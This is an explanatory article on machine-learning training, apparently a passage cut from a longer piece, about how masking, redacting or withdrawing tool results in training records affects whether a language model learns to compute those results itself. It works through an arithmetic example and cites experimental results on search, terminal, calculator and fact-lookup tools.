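# How hiding tool results during training can teach a model to compute them

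## Tool-use training records and the ways to hide a tool's result

A large language model is a program that continues text, and many current models can also use tools as they write. The model writes a request to a calculator, a search engine or an image-processing program. Software outside the model carries out the request and inserts the answer into the text, and the model reads the answer before continuing. Developers teach models to do this with written records of tool use, and they often hide the tool's answers during training. Some leave the answers readable but do not score the model on predicting them, while others remove them from the text.

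Researchers disagree about how hiding a tool's results affects the model. A model that trains without the calculator's answers may learn to multiply, because the rest of the record is hard to predict without multiplying. Published work also gives reasons to think that hiding the answers keeps the model from learning to multiply, that it has little effect, or that it teaches the model to make up answers.

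A *trajectory* is the training record of one task, made up of the question, the model's text, its tool calls, the tool results and the final answer. A *tool call* is the text in which the model requests something from a tool, including the arguments, such as the numbers to multiply. A *tool result* is whatever the tool returns, which many papers call an "observation". *Guided by Trajectories* (Gong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) represents a trajectory as a list of steps, each containing a piece of reasoning, a tool call and its result. *Absorption*, usually called "internalization" in the literature, means that a model gains, in its own weights, an ability or fact that the tool had supplied.

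### How a model learns from such records

Models are trained on text that software has split into tokens, which are words or word fragments. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss over the whole text. Each token therefore has two roles, as input for predicting later tokens and as a target to be predicted from earlier ones. A developer can remove either role and keep the other.

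Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a smaller, more specialised set of texts, in this case trajectories. No tool needs to run at this stage. In *Thinking with Programming Vision*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on about 5,000 trajectories, using tool results they had saved when they built the dataset.

A stronger model often writes the trajectories. This is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's text. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialCLI*, gave a large model tools for locating objects in a picture, outlining them, measuring depth and judging pose. They recorded its complete solutions, threw out any with malformed calls, failed tools or wrong answers, and fine-tuned smaller models on the rest. The student learns the teacher's tool-calling habits along with its reasoning, though *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models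 with Retrieval and Code Tools* (2025) warns that small students may still struggle to write code that runs.

Reinforcement learning doesn't train the model on a fixed text. In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the model writes its own attempt at a question. When it finishes a search query, the system pauses it, runs the search, inserts the passages found and lets it continue, until it gives an answer or runs out of permitted searches. The model is rewarded only when its final answer matches the correct one, and nobody supplies the right intermediate steps. In one common variant, the model makes several attempts at the same question, and training makes the tokens of the better-than-average attempts more probable.

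### One record in four versions

Suppose a shop orders 37 boxes at 48 dollars each and pays 15 dollars for delivery, and the question is what it owes. The model works out that it needs a product and calls a calculator. The finished trajectory, after the question, runs:

> The boxes cost [calculator: 37*48 → 1776] dollars; with 15 for delivery the total is 1791.

The call is 37*48 and the result is 1776. The words after the result are called *dependent text* because their content depends on it, though in this example only the number 1791 does. The phrase "with 15 for delivery" would be the same whatever the boxes cost.

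In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) gave an early way to measure such dependence. They had a model insert candidate tool calls into ordinary web text, then compared its loss on the words that followed under three conditions: with the call and its result, with the call alone, and with neither. They kept a call only if including its result brought the loss at least a set margin below the lower of the other two. A call dividing 735 by 499 just before a sentence that needed the quotient, 1.47, scored well. A call dividing 85 by 23 before a sentence about an unrelated 65% scored slightly below zero. The measure's weights fall to zero after five tokens, so it would miss the 1791 in the shop's record.

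Four versions of the record differ in what the model reads where the result stood, and in which tokens it has to predict.

| Version | What the model reads at the result's place | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Result read and trained on | 1776 | The call, 1776 and the dependent text with 1791 |
| Loss masking | 1776 | The call and the dependent text with 1791 |
| Redaction | A placeholder such as "[result removed]" | The call and the dependent text with 1791 |
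| Tool withdrawal | Whatever the model wrote there itself, or nothing | No fixed text; reward acts on everything the model wrote |

**Result read and trained on.** The simplest method is to train on the tool's result like any other text. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, did this with GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems whose solutions contain calculator annotations. They computed the loss over all training tokens and used the calculator only at test time, to override the model's own digits. Schick and colleagues also used the ordinary language-modelling loss. The approach later fell out of favour, but Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) returned to it in *Don't Mask the Environment*. They trained models on 50,000 records of computer terminal work, in which the terminal's output made up about 45% of the tokens. They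 included that output in the loss on the theory that a model will choose commands better if it can predict what they do.

**Loss masking.** Here the result stays in the text, and the model reads it, but a wrong prediction of it costs nothing. Guo and colleagues write the rule as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} m_t \log p(y_t \mid \text{everything before } y_t)$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for a token that the model should learn to write and 0 for any other. In the shop's record, the question and the 1776 get 0; the call and the closing words get 1. Because 1776 is in plain view when the model reaches 1791, the only arithmetic that this token rewards is adding 15.

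Zhang and colleagues describe loss masking as the standard convention for fine-tuning on trajectories, but developers give different reasons for it, and no single explanation of what it does is as well established as the convention itself. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, argues that masking is non-negotiable because a model trained on tool results learns to invent them confidently instead of calling the tool. Jin and colleagues mask retrieved passages in reinforcement learning because doing so makes training more stable. *AgentMath* (2025) masks the output of a code interpreter so that the model does not memorise it, which comes closest to a claim about absorption.

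**Redaction.** Redaction removes the result from the text that the model reads, often leaving a *placeholder*, a fixed phrase in its place. The shop's record becomes:

> The boxes cost [calculator: 37*48 → result removed] dollars; with 15 for delivery the total is 1791.

The 1791 is still in the file and still counts in the loss. Since it is 1776 plus 15, it can indirectly make the hidden result a training target. Someone who searched the file for 1776 would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the calculator's contribution was gone.

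Some formats leave a hidden result even more visible in the surrounding text. A typical GSM8K solution puts the calculation 4*2=8 in brackets and then repeats the 8 in the next words, "8 dozen cookies". *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023), which converts several such datasets to a common form, notes that removing the calculator tags leaves ordinary sentences. Those sentences still contain the numbers. To remove every trace of a result, a developer would also have to cut or rewrite the text that depends on it, which in the shop example would remove the answer to the question.

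Redaction also works on results that are not text. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, studied models that crop and enlarge parts of a picture. They kept each call, with its coordinates and its description of what to look for, but replaced the enlarged image with the phrase "[Image output skipped]". The placeholder appeared both in training and in later use, so the model never learned that an enlarged image would follow a call. The original picture remained visible, as 37 and 48 do in the redacted record above.

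The fourth version, **tool withdrawal**, switches the tool off during training, either at once or gradually, so the model must continue without its results. *Tool-to-Self* (Cui, Dong and colleagues, 2026) did this gradually with tools that help a model read images. Each time the model calls a tool, the training system decides at random whether to run it. The probability that the tool runs starts at one and falls on a preset schedule, separately for each tool. If the tool doesn't run, the model has to write the result itself and continue reasoning from it.

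Early in such training, the shop's model would receive 1776 from the calculator. Later, it would write 37*48 and then its own value for the result. If that value is 1766, the total is 1781, which earns no reward for correctness. Cui and colleagues add a second reward. The real tool still runs, but its result is hidden from the model, and the model earns more reward the closer its own value is to that result. A simpler scheme would reward only the final answer, which would give the model far less information when the answer is wrong.

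*SKILL0* (2026) also uses gradual withdrawal, but for written instructions, which the paper calls skills, instead of tools. Each training stage allows fewer skill files than the last, until the model works with none. The limit falls linearly so that the text the model reads never changes too abruptly between stages.

A redacted trajectory still contains the correct total, 1791, which the teacher or the original run wrote with the calculator's help, and every pass trains the model to produce that number. Under withdrawal, the model writes its own ending. If it never reaches the right total, a reward given only for correct answers provides no training signal.

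### Facts, procedures and calls

"The model learned it from the tool" can mean three things, and the shop's record contains an example of each. The model could memorise a fact, such as that 37*48 is 1776, which doesn't help it compute 38*47. It could learn a procedure for multiplying, which gives 1786 for 38*47 even though no record contains that product. Or it could learn to use the calculator when a price must be multiplied by a quantity, and which two numbers to pass, but this skill is useless when the tool is switched off.

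The difference between learning a tool's result and learning to call the tool is especially clear for facts. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) treats a fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birthplace, Ajaccio. Knowing that people have birthplaces helps a model with many texts, but knowing Napoleon's helps with almost nothing else. A model can therefore do well by learning how to phrase the lookup and leaving the value in a database.

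Schick and colleagues found that a model can learn to be somewhat selective about when it calls a tool. On a test that asks for a fact missing from a sentence, their model called a tool on 40.3% of the items under ordinary decoding. It scored 44.3 on the items where it made no call, compared with 34.9 on the whole test with tools disabled, so it was calling more often where its own knowledge was weaker. This selectivity disappeared when the researchers made the model more likely to call a tool.

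Absorption means learning facts and procedures from a tool, not learning to call it, and the natural way to look for it is a *tool-free test*, which evaluates the model with the tool switched off. *Toolformer* includes an early one on ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems. The tool-trained model scored 14.8 with its tools disabled and 40.4 with the calculator, while a model fine-tuned on the same texts without any calls scored 9.6. Schick and colleagues suggest that exposure to many calls and results improved the model's own mathematics. That may be right, but only a few thousand of the training examples involved the calculator, and the scoring accepted the first number the model wrote, so practice at producing a number in the right place could account for part of the gain. The training neither masked nor removed the tool results, so the experiment shows that some absorption can happen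 when nothing is hidden.

### Two opposite aims

Some developers hide results to keep an ability outside the model, in a tool that someone can later remove or restrict. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case for capability control, meaning hard limits on what an AI system can do, whatever the context and however cleverly a user asks. It distinguishes suppressing an ability, which leaves it in the weights for a determined user to recover, from removing it, and reports that common training methods mostly suppress. It also counts restrictions on tool access among the controls that operate outside the model. If an ability existed only in a tool, revoking access would leave nothing in the weights to recover, provided training had not already moved the ability into the model.

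Zhao and colleagues pursue the same aim with facts. They mask looked-up values during a model's initial training so that the facts stay in an external database, where an editor can correct or delete them without retraining the model. *KARLA* (2026) also masks its lookups, to reduce the pressure to store facts in the weights. But in 10% of lookups it also redacts a successful result, replacing it with a failure mark, so that the model learns to fall back on its own memory when the database has no entry.

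Other developers hide tool results because they want the model to do the tools' work itself. Each tool call takes time, lengthens the text that the model must process and makes the finished product depend on outside software that can fail. Cui and colleagues report that their model runs 3.6 times faster without tools than with them. Shao and colleagues' model still writes tool calls, but it takes 29 to 46% less time per question because no image comes back for it to process. Zhou and colleagues wanted one model that could work with or without tools. After tool training, they rewrote successful trajectories as plain reasoning, with the tools' findings put into words, and trained the model to produce that reasoning unaided while it continued to practise with the tools. On MindCube, a test of spatial reasoning, their 8-billion-parameter base model scored 29.3%, and the trained version scored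 84.6% with tools and 73.8% without. A developer who had restricted access to those tools to limit what the model could do would have to count the 73.8% as a failure of that restriction.

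## The case that readable but unscored results keep the skill outside the model

A developer who wants an ability to stay in a tool has a good reason to choose loss masking. A model that can read the calculator's answer can copy it, and copying is far easier to learn than multiplying. Once copying works, training puts almost no pressure on the model to learn another way to get the answer.

A model could learn multiplication from two places in the shop's record. Suppose the record reads "[calculator: 37*48 → 1776], so the boxes cost 1776 dollars". Predicting the first 1776 from the call requires multiplication, so scoring it would train the model to multiply. Masking removes it from the loss. The second 1776 is still scored, but the model can copy it from the first.

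A token changes the weights more when the model predicts it badly. If the model gives the right token probability $p$, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's raw score is $-(1-p)$. A model that can neither copy nor multiply might give the second 1776 a probability of 0.01, so the slope has size 0.99. After the model learns to copy, the probability might be 0.99 and the slope's size 0.01. Learning to multiply would also lower the loss, but copying has already removed nearly all of it.

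This case combines two claims. The first is that a model that can read a tool result doesn't need to work it out to predict the later text. The second is that masking the result from the loss removes direct training on the result itself. Most published experiments test only one of these claims.

At most, the argument shows that training puts little pressure on the model to compute the results itself, so the model could still learn to do so. Corrections from later words pass back through the model's processing of the unscored result, so training still changes how the model handles it, though mostly toward using it well. Some visual models have learned to do part of their tools' work even though the results stayed readable.

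### Why developers mask

Few developers mask results for this reason. Most do it to keep training stable. In reinforcement learning without a mask, the reward acts on the passages the search engine returned as well as on the model's own words. The model would then become more likely to produce the encyclopedia paragraph it had just read if its answer was correct, and less likely if its answer was wrong, regardless of the paragraph's quality.

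In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) mask search results on the same grounds. During training, they replace the search engine with a language model, which saves the fees for tens of thousands of real searches. They fine-tuned this second model to write useful or unhelpful documents on request, and they raise the share of unhelpful ones as training goes on. The results get worse but never disappear, so this is not tool withdrawal. The trained model uses Google in the final tests.

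Sun's group and Jin and colleagues also trained models without the mask, and both tested on seven sets of factual questions. The figures are the average percentages of answers that were exactly correct.

| Model | With masking | Without masking |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 43.1 | 34.3 |
| Jin and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 30.3 | 26.2 |
| Sun and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 36.07 | 34.53 |

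Masking helps on average, but not on every collection. Jin's unmasked 3-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the masked version on the two collections where both scored lowest, and Sun's two models tied on two of the seven collections.

The search engine was on in all of these tests, so they show that masking produces a better searcher but not whether any facts moved into the weights. Finding out would require comparing the masked and unmasked models with search turned off. Jin and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning without a search engine, and its average of 27.6% provides a baseline. If masking keeps facts out of the weights, the masked model should do worse than the unmasked one without search, and perhaps worse than 27.6% as well.

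The choice of training records can have a similar effect to the mask. In *Tool-Star*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025) first had a model attempt each question without tools. They then fine-tuned it on plain reasoning for questions it could already answer, and on tool-using records for questions it got right only with tools. They wanted to avoid needless calls, but this selection also supplies readable tool results where the model lacks an ability. If the copying argument is right, those records do little to teach it those abilities.

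### Predicting the terminal

The search experiments don't measure whether a model can produce a tool's results itself, but Zhang and colleagues came much closer to measuring this with computer terminals. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on the same records, scoring the terminal's output for one copy and masking it for the other. They then tested how well each copy predicted the output's tokens in 300 unseen records, given the true text before each one.

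The copy trained on the output predicted it better than the original model did, while the masked copy predicted most of it worse. Some of the first copy's improvement is trivial, because every output in these records opens with the same phrase, but it also did better on later text that varies between commands, such as error messages. So the model had learned something about what commands do in its original training, and it lost part of that knowledge when fine-tuned with the mask.

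This is the best evidence available for a developer who hopes masking will keep an ability in the tool and out of the model, because the two copies differ only in the mask. But nobody tested either copy on terminal work without a terminal. The copies only had to predict the next word of an error message from its correct beginning, which is easier than producing the whole message.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at how the two kinds of learning interact. At intervals during training, they calculated the direction of weight change that would improve prediction of the commands and the direction that would improve prediction of the output. They compared the two using a cosine, which is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. The cosine began at 0.83 and fell to the level of noise within 10 to 20 of the 781 training steps.

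Learning to write commands therefore also teaches a model something about their results, but only for the first few steps. By the end, the masked copy's gradient for the output, meaning the size of the correction it would still need, was about 41 times its gradient for the commands. In the other copy, the output gradient was about half the command gradient.

Because the two gradients point in unrelated directions, a step along one should barely change the other's loss, so their directions alone don't explain why the masked copy got worse than the original. One gradient is much larger than the other, so a conflict too slight to show up in the cosine might explain the decline. This is a guess, which the measurements neither confirm nor rule out.

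Masking did the model fairly little harm. The masked and unmasked copies performed about equally well after fine-tuning, and their results diverged only after further reinforcement learning, in which neither copy trained on the output. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 7.2% at the first attempt if it had trained on the output during fine-tuning and 5.6% if it had not. With 8 billion parameters, the masked version solved more tasks than the unmasked one on single attempts (12.3% to 11.0%) but fewer when each had sixteen tries at every task (23.6% to 27.0%).

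One control suggests that the models learn the link between a command and its consequence. When Zhang and colleagues trained the larger model on outputs taken from other records, its first-attempt score after fine-tuning was 3.7%, compared with 7.9% with the true outputs. Unrelated logs that were easy to tell apart from real results did not lower the score in this way, so plausible but false outputs seem to harm the model more than irrelevant ones.

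The two groups trained on tool results in different ways, which may explain why these findings seem to conflict with the search ablations, where such training did clear harm. Zhang and colleagues trained the model to predict the tool results as ordinary text. Jin's unmasked model had reward applied to them, which made the same passage more or less likely depending on how the attempt ended.

Zhang's group also tried a method called ECHO, which adds a small amount of ordinary prediction of the output to reinforcement learning. When training started from the masked 4-billion-parameter copy, the first-attempt score went from 5.6% to 5.9%. With 8 billion parameters, the single-attempt score fell from 12.3% to 9.6%, while the score over sixteen attempts rose from 23.6% to 25.8%. These results are mixed, but training did not break down. The trouble in the search experiments probably came from rewarding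 the results, which a model can learn to predict without that reward.

### Taking the calculator away

A small student experiment included the tool-free test that the larger studies lack. It used Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. For example, given 44, 19 and 35, a player can reach 98 by adding them. The model had half a billion parameters. It received a reward of 1 for a correct expression, 0.1 for a well-formed wrong one and 0 for anything else.

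The model first needed to acquire the habit of calling a calculator, since prompting alone didn't produce it. The experimenters fine-tuned it on 4,900 solutions from a model fourteen times larger, all of which used the calculator and reached the target. They then gave it 100 steps of reinforcement learning in one of three ways: with no calculator, with a calculator always on, or with gradual withdrawal. Under withdrawal, the probability that the calculator worked in a given attempt fell in a straight line from one to zero over the first two thirds of training:

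$$p(t) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{t}{\tfrac{2}{3}T}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the current training step and $T$ is the total number of steps. The last third of training had no calculator. Whenever the calculator ran, the model could read its result, but the loss excluded it.

The table gives each model's pass@1, the share of problems it solved in one attempt, and its pass@8, the share it solved at least once in eight attempts.

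| Calculator during reinforcement learning | Tool-free pass@1 | Tool-free pass@8 | pass@1 with calculator | pass@8 with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.368 | 0.602 | 0.484 | 0.615 |
| Always on | 0.036 | 0.212 | 0.543 | 0.721 |
| Gradually withdrawn | 0.368 | 0.650 | 0.488 | 0.643 |

The model that always had a calculator solved more than half the problems with it and almost none without it. It seems to have learned very little usable arithmetic from 100 steps of reading correct results, as the copying argument predicts.

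But the low score may have another cause. In about two thirds of its tool-free attempts, this model still wrote calls to the missing calculator. In one, it had to make 17 from 49, 41 and 73. It called for 73 − 49 − 41, got no reply, and wrote 17 as if that were the answer. It kept writing calls, 135 in all, until it ran out of space, and never submitted a solution. Such an attempt shows that the model depended on the tool, but it is weaker evidence of whether the model could have done the sum.

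The expression equals −17, not 17, although the experimenters treat it as correct. The right solution was 49 + 41 − 73. So the model was waiting for a calculator and also had the arithmetic wrong.

The tool-free test had 800 attempts, sixteen at each of 50 problems, and the score of 0.036 means about 29 succeeded. Roughly 270 attempts contained no call. Even if all 29 successes came from those, the model solved only about 11% of them, well below the other two models' 37%. Dependence therefore probably explains only part of the low score, though the attempts without calls may not be typical of what the model can do.

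A low tool-free score also doesn't prove that the tool replaced the skill, because training can damage an ability that the tool never supplied. Dong and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter model trained by Jin's method to use a search engine. It scored 26.0 on a set of mathematics problems, while the model it started from scored 63.0. Copying search results can't explain that drop, because a search engine does not do algebra. Similar damage could account for part of the fall in Countdown. A tool-free score from before reinforcement learning would help to tell, but the comparison doesn't include one.

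Gradually withdrawing the calculator undid the harm done by a permanent one, but there is no sign that the calculator taught the model anything extra. On single attempts, the model scored exactly the same as one that never had a calculator in reinforcement learning, and its small lead across eight attempts is well within the margin of error. Its reward did keep rising after the calculator had gone, from 0.420 to 0.485, which the experimenters take as evidence that it had absorbed arithmetic. But a model that practises without a calculator for a third of its training would be expected to improve anyway.

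Countdown is also a loose test of arithmetic, because the answer is an expression, not a number. In the solution the experimenters chose to illustrate absorbed arithmetic, the model gave 44 × 19 as 876, when it is 836. It rejected the product as too large, tried adding instead, and received full marks.

The harm depended on a strong habit of calling the calculator. The experimenters repeated the three conditions starting from a model fine-tuned on 865 of its own solutions, which rarely called the calculator even when it could. Having the calculator available did no measurable damage to this model, whose tool-free pass@1 was 0.551 with no calculator, 0.579 with one always on and 0.560 with withdrawal.

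These results come from one training run per condition and 50 test problems. The choice of problems can't explain a gap as large as the one between 0.036 and 0.368, but a second run might have gone differently. Since every run with a calculator masked the calculator's results, the experiment doesn't show what the mask contributed. A fourth condition, with the calculator always on and its results scored, would have tested that directly.

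### Facts kept in a database

The case for leaving things in the tool has firmer theoretical support when the tool supplies facts. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) compares in-weight learning, where a model memorises facts, with in-tool learning, where it looks them up. The facts are details about invented people, such as a birthplace or an occupation.

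Memorising has a minimum cost. Suppose a model has $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each. It can then be in at most $2^{bP}$ different states, and it needs a separate state for every database that it might have to reproduce. If there are $N$ people, and attribute $a$ can take $|V_a|$ values, counting the possible databases gives

$$P \ge \frac{N}{b} \sum_a \log_2 |V_a|$$

The number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the number of people. In the experiments, each person had one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. That is about 31 bits per person, or 8 per fact. Earlier work found that language models can store about 2 bits per parameter in practice. At that capacity, each fact should require at least four parameters, and the trained models needed about eight.

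A lookup has no such requirement, because the model only copies the person's name from the question into the query and then copies the returned value into the answer. Houliston and colleagues prove that a fixed model with at most eight layers can do this for any number of people.

Their experiments with very small models show when training finds that solution. As the number of facts grew, models without a database had to keep getting larger to recall 95% of them. Models with a database needed similar growth up to about 1,000 facts, then no more. Models trained on fewer facts had memorised them even though they could look them up. When given a database with different contents, these models did worse than one that gave the same answer to every question.

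The copying argument does not hold when there are so few facts that memorising them is as easy as copying them. A model is therefore most likely to memorise a tool's results when the tool serves a short list of often-repeated facts. The figure of 1,000 comes from models with at most 600,000 parameters, and it would be unwise to apply it to larger ones, which have far more room to memorise.

Houliston and colleagues studied pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters. Once the set of facts was large enough, the models learned the lookup in fewer than 20 training steps, regardless of how many more facts the database held, while memorising took longer with each added fact. Memorising also lowered the models' scores on a general language test, especially for smaller models. Learning the lookup left those scores and the models' other output almost unchanged. This is consistent with few facts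 having entered the weights, though testing recall without the tool would give more direct evidence.

These experiments compare having a database with not having one, so they don't show what effect masking has. Zhao and colleagues do mask their lookups, from the start of training. This timing matters because an ordinary model has already been trained on most well-known facts as plain text, with every word scored, by the time a developer fine-tunes it, and masking at that stage can't remove them. Masking from the start avoids this, but only for the facts that the training text marks as lookups. If another sentence states Napoleon's birthplace without a lookup, the model learns it in the usual way.

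Looking facts up also saves fewer parameters when the facts follow a pattern. When Houliston and colleagues gave members of the same family the same birthplace, address and occupation, models needed fewer parameters to memorise the same number of facts. Multiplication is the extreme case, since one procedure of fixed size covers every pair of numbers. A model that is short of space therefore saves far less by leaving multiplication to a calculator than by leaving a million birthdays in a database. If multiplication stays outside the model, that is almost entirely because the model can read the calculator's answer.

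## The case that removing results teaches the model to compute them

Redaction removes the number the model would otherwise copy, but it leaves the total that depends on that number. When the model reaches the total in the shop's redacted record, its context contains 37, 48, 15 and a placeholder, and training still pushes it towards 1791. Suppose the model can't multiply but has learned roughly how large such totals are. If it spreads its probability evenly over the thousand numbers from 1,000 to 1,999, its loss on the full number is 6.9. Working out the last digit leaves a hundred candidates and a loss of 4.6, since seven times eight ends in 6 and adding 15 makes the total end in 1. A rough estimate that also places the total within a range of a hundred leaves ten candidates and a loss of 2.3, which the model has to multiply to remove.

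The model could also memorise that this question ends in 1791, which works for a record repeated often in training but not for a new one. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a large model could memorise every product. Longer numbers have too many pairs to memorise, so only a procedure for multiplying them lowers the loss across a large, varied set of records.

The total therefore acts as a label for the hidden product, meaning a correct answer attached to a training example, because subtracting 15 from 1791 gives exactly 1776. Other text that depends on the product can be a much weaker label. If the record had ended "which is over the 1,500-dollar budget", the model could predict those words from a rough estimate of the product, so training on them would at best teach it to estimate.

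The label is strongest when the next sentence repeats the result outright:

> [calculator: 37*48 → result removed], so the boxes cost 1776 dollars. With 15 for delivery the total is 1791.

The model is now trained to predict 1776 a few words after the placeholder, which is nearly the same as training it on the calculator's result directly. With the calculator's reply deleted, the model has to multiply to get the number instead of copying it. GSM8K solutions routinely repeat their results like this, so a developer who redacts the calculator's replies to keep the model from learning arithmetic may end up teaching it arithmetic.

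The argument applies only if the model can see enough to work out the result. It can in the multiplication example, but it couldn't if the tool had looked up today's exchange rate. The argument also shows only that multiplying would lower the loss, and training may leave the model relying on the tricks instead.

### Addition without the working

Work on addition shows most clearly that a model can learn from answers after what produced them has been removed. Models add better when they write out their working first, but the working makes every answer longer. In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) wanted a model that could answer without it.

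They fine-tuned a small model, T5-small, on 500 additions with the working written out. This model, the teacher, then got 93% of sums right on numbers of up to eight digits. It solved practice problems in the same way, and a program stripped out the working and kept the final answers. The student began as a copy of the teacher, and training taught it to give those answers straight from the question. Its loss was

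$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\log P_{\text{student}}(f(y)\mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is a sum, $y$ is everything the teacher writes in response, and $f(y)$ is the final answer alone. In practice the student matched the teacher's probabilities for each token, estimated from 100 samples, which carries more information than a single answer.

Before this training, the student got 0% of sums right when it had to answer directly. Afterwards it got 94.7% right on 10,000 problems it had not seen. It could not have memorised the sums of all pairs of eight-digit numbers, so it must have learned a procedure. It did slightly better than its teacher, although some of the teacher's answers were presumably wrong. One possible reason is that working through many steps gives the teacher many chances to make mistakes, and scattered mistakes don't form a pattern that a student can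 learn.

Snell and colleagues also tried two more obvious ways of combining working and answers. They trained one model to write out the working and then, separately, to answer directly, and it reached 72%. They trained another on both in a single run, as unrelated tasks, and it reached 61%. Distillation beat both by more than 20 points. The paper reports that all the methods used the same amount of training data, but if that refers to the 500 worked problems, distillation had an advantage, because the teacher could keep answering new practice problems for as long as the experimenters supplied them.

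A model trained on redacted calculator records has a harder task than this student had. The student could already add digit by digit in writing and had to learn to do it without the writing, but the calculator's record contains no working. The evidence doesn't include a comparison with a model that had only ever seen answers.

A second experiment comes closer to that. The teacher was an 11-billion-parameter model that had learned written addition and got 97% of sums right. The student started from the original model, which had not learned written addition. It trained on 10,000 of the teacher's answers, mixed with 65,536 examples of other tasks to preserve its general abilities. Its accuracy on direct addition rose from 1% to only 17%. The student's unfamiliarity with written addition may explain the poor result, but so may a lack of practice, since it made three passes over its examples while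 the small models in the comparison training runs made at least a thousand.

What the model did learn carried over to questions in a different format from the exercise. Its score on simple word problems, such as how many turkeys two people have between them, rose from 17% to 30%, while its score on following instructions barely changed (57 to 58).

These experiments hide reasoning rather than a tool's result, but for the student the difference is smaller than it sounds. In both cases it has to predict the answer from the question, and the answer looks the same whether it came from written working or a calculator. The analogy is weaker when it comes to what the student can already do. It is also weaker for the task itself, because a language model can do addition without writing out steps much more easily than multiplication.

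### One pass or many

A language model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed stack of layers. If it writes out intermediate results, it can read them back and start again from the first layer, but otherwise the whole calculation has to fit within the stack. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) explains why the number of layers then limits how many dependent steps the model can carry out, however long the text is. Later positions can use what the model worked out at earlier ones, but a result that appears at one layer is available only to the layers above it.

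In the redacted record, the words between the call and the total are already fixed, so the model can't write out any intermediate steps. It has to find the product and add 15 to it before it produces the first digit of 1791. When the next sentence repeats 1776, the model only has to find the product at that point, and can then read it back for the addition.

Multiplication is a bad candidate for this kind of calculation. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that the models it tested did very well on addition and very poorly on multiplication when they answered without reasoning. Models did better at multiplication only when they could write at length, using between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens per calculation. The jump from 0% to 94.7% in addition is therefore weak evidence that the shop's model would learn to multiply in the same way. *Learning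 through Internalization* (2026) gives the general idea some theoretical support. It proves, for a simplified model, that training in phases can move a chain of written steps into one pass. The task it uses is parity, which means determining whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones.

### Writing the tool's work out

Instead of leaving a gap where the result was, a developer can fill it with working. The shop's record might become:

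> Fifty times 37 is 1850, and taking away twice 37, or 74, leaves 1776. With 15 for delivery the total is 1791.

A model trained on this text learns to do the calculation in writing, in steps that are each easy enough for one forward pass. The method removes the tool call but leaves its result, 1776, visible as a scored target that follows from the words before it.

*Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that produces such records automatically. One model attempted about 25,000 mathematics problems using SymPy, a software library for exact algebra and calculus, and the researchers kept the 11,600 solutions that ended in the right answer. For each tool call, a translator model received the tool's name, description and arguments, and worked the problem out in words without needing the tool's result. A judge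 model compared the translator's answer with the real result and, if they differed, had the translator try again. A final model merged everything into one continuous solution that mentions no tools.

After the translator failed several times, the system kept the original call and result for the last model to work from, so some results probably reached the student with little explanation. The translator failed more often on inequalities and systems of equations, and almost never on factoring or finding the degree of a polynomial.

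Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on these solutions and tested it without tools.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition) | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| Olympiad Bench (competition) | 41.2 | 43.1 |
| AMC (competition) | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| MATH500 (mixed difficulty) | 82.4 | 78.2 |
| GSM8K (school problems) | 95.5 | 91.1 |

The paper presents the gains on hard problems as evidence that the model learned from the tools. These gains are small, and AIME and AMC have so few questions that a gain of one or two points means at most a handful of extra correct answers. The losses are better established. On MATH500, the trained model got 21 fewer problems right out of 500. The paper also compares the student only with itself before training. Before crediting the tool with any gain, a developer would want to know how the student would have done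 if trained on solutions that the same stronger model wrote without a tool.

The researchers attribute the losses to solutions that had become too elaborate for easy questions. In their example, the model had to add the weights of several animals. It turned a "blue beetle" into a "blue disgosition", misread which animal was 20 pounds heavier than the red bird, and answered 270 instead of 260. Its arithmetic was correct, so more practice at calculation would not have helped.

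The translator in this system has to make up steps that lead to the tool's answer, and those steps may be unrelated to how the tool found it. *The Imitation Game* (2026) takes the steps from the program itself. A model inserts print statements into a correct program without changing anything else, and the values the program prints when run become the basis for written reasoning.

Written steps may still be a poor substitute for the tool. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, compared three ways of solving 40 kinds of algorithmic task. Running the model's code on a computer beat reasoning in ordinary language by 31.6 percentage points. When the model wrote code and worked through it in text instead of running it, it gained only 0.15 points over ordinary reasoning. They didn't train the model to carry out programs, and such training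 might narrow the gap. But the result suggests that writing a problem as code helps very little, and that most of the benefit comes from the computer carrying out every step correctly.

### Visible actions and hidden reasoning

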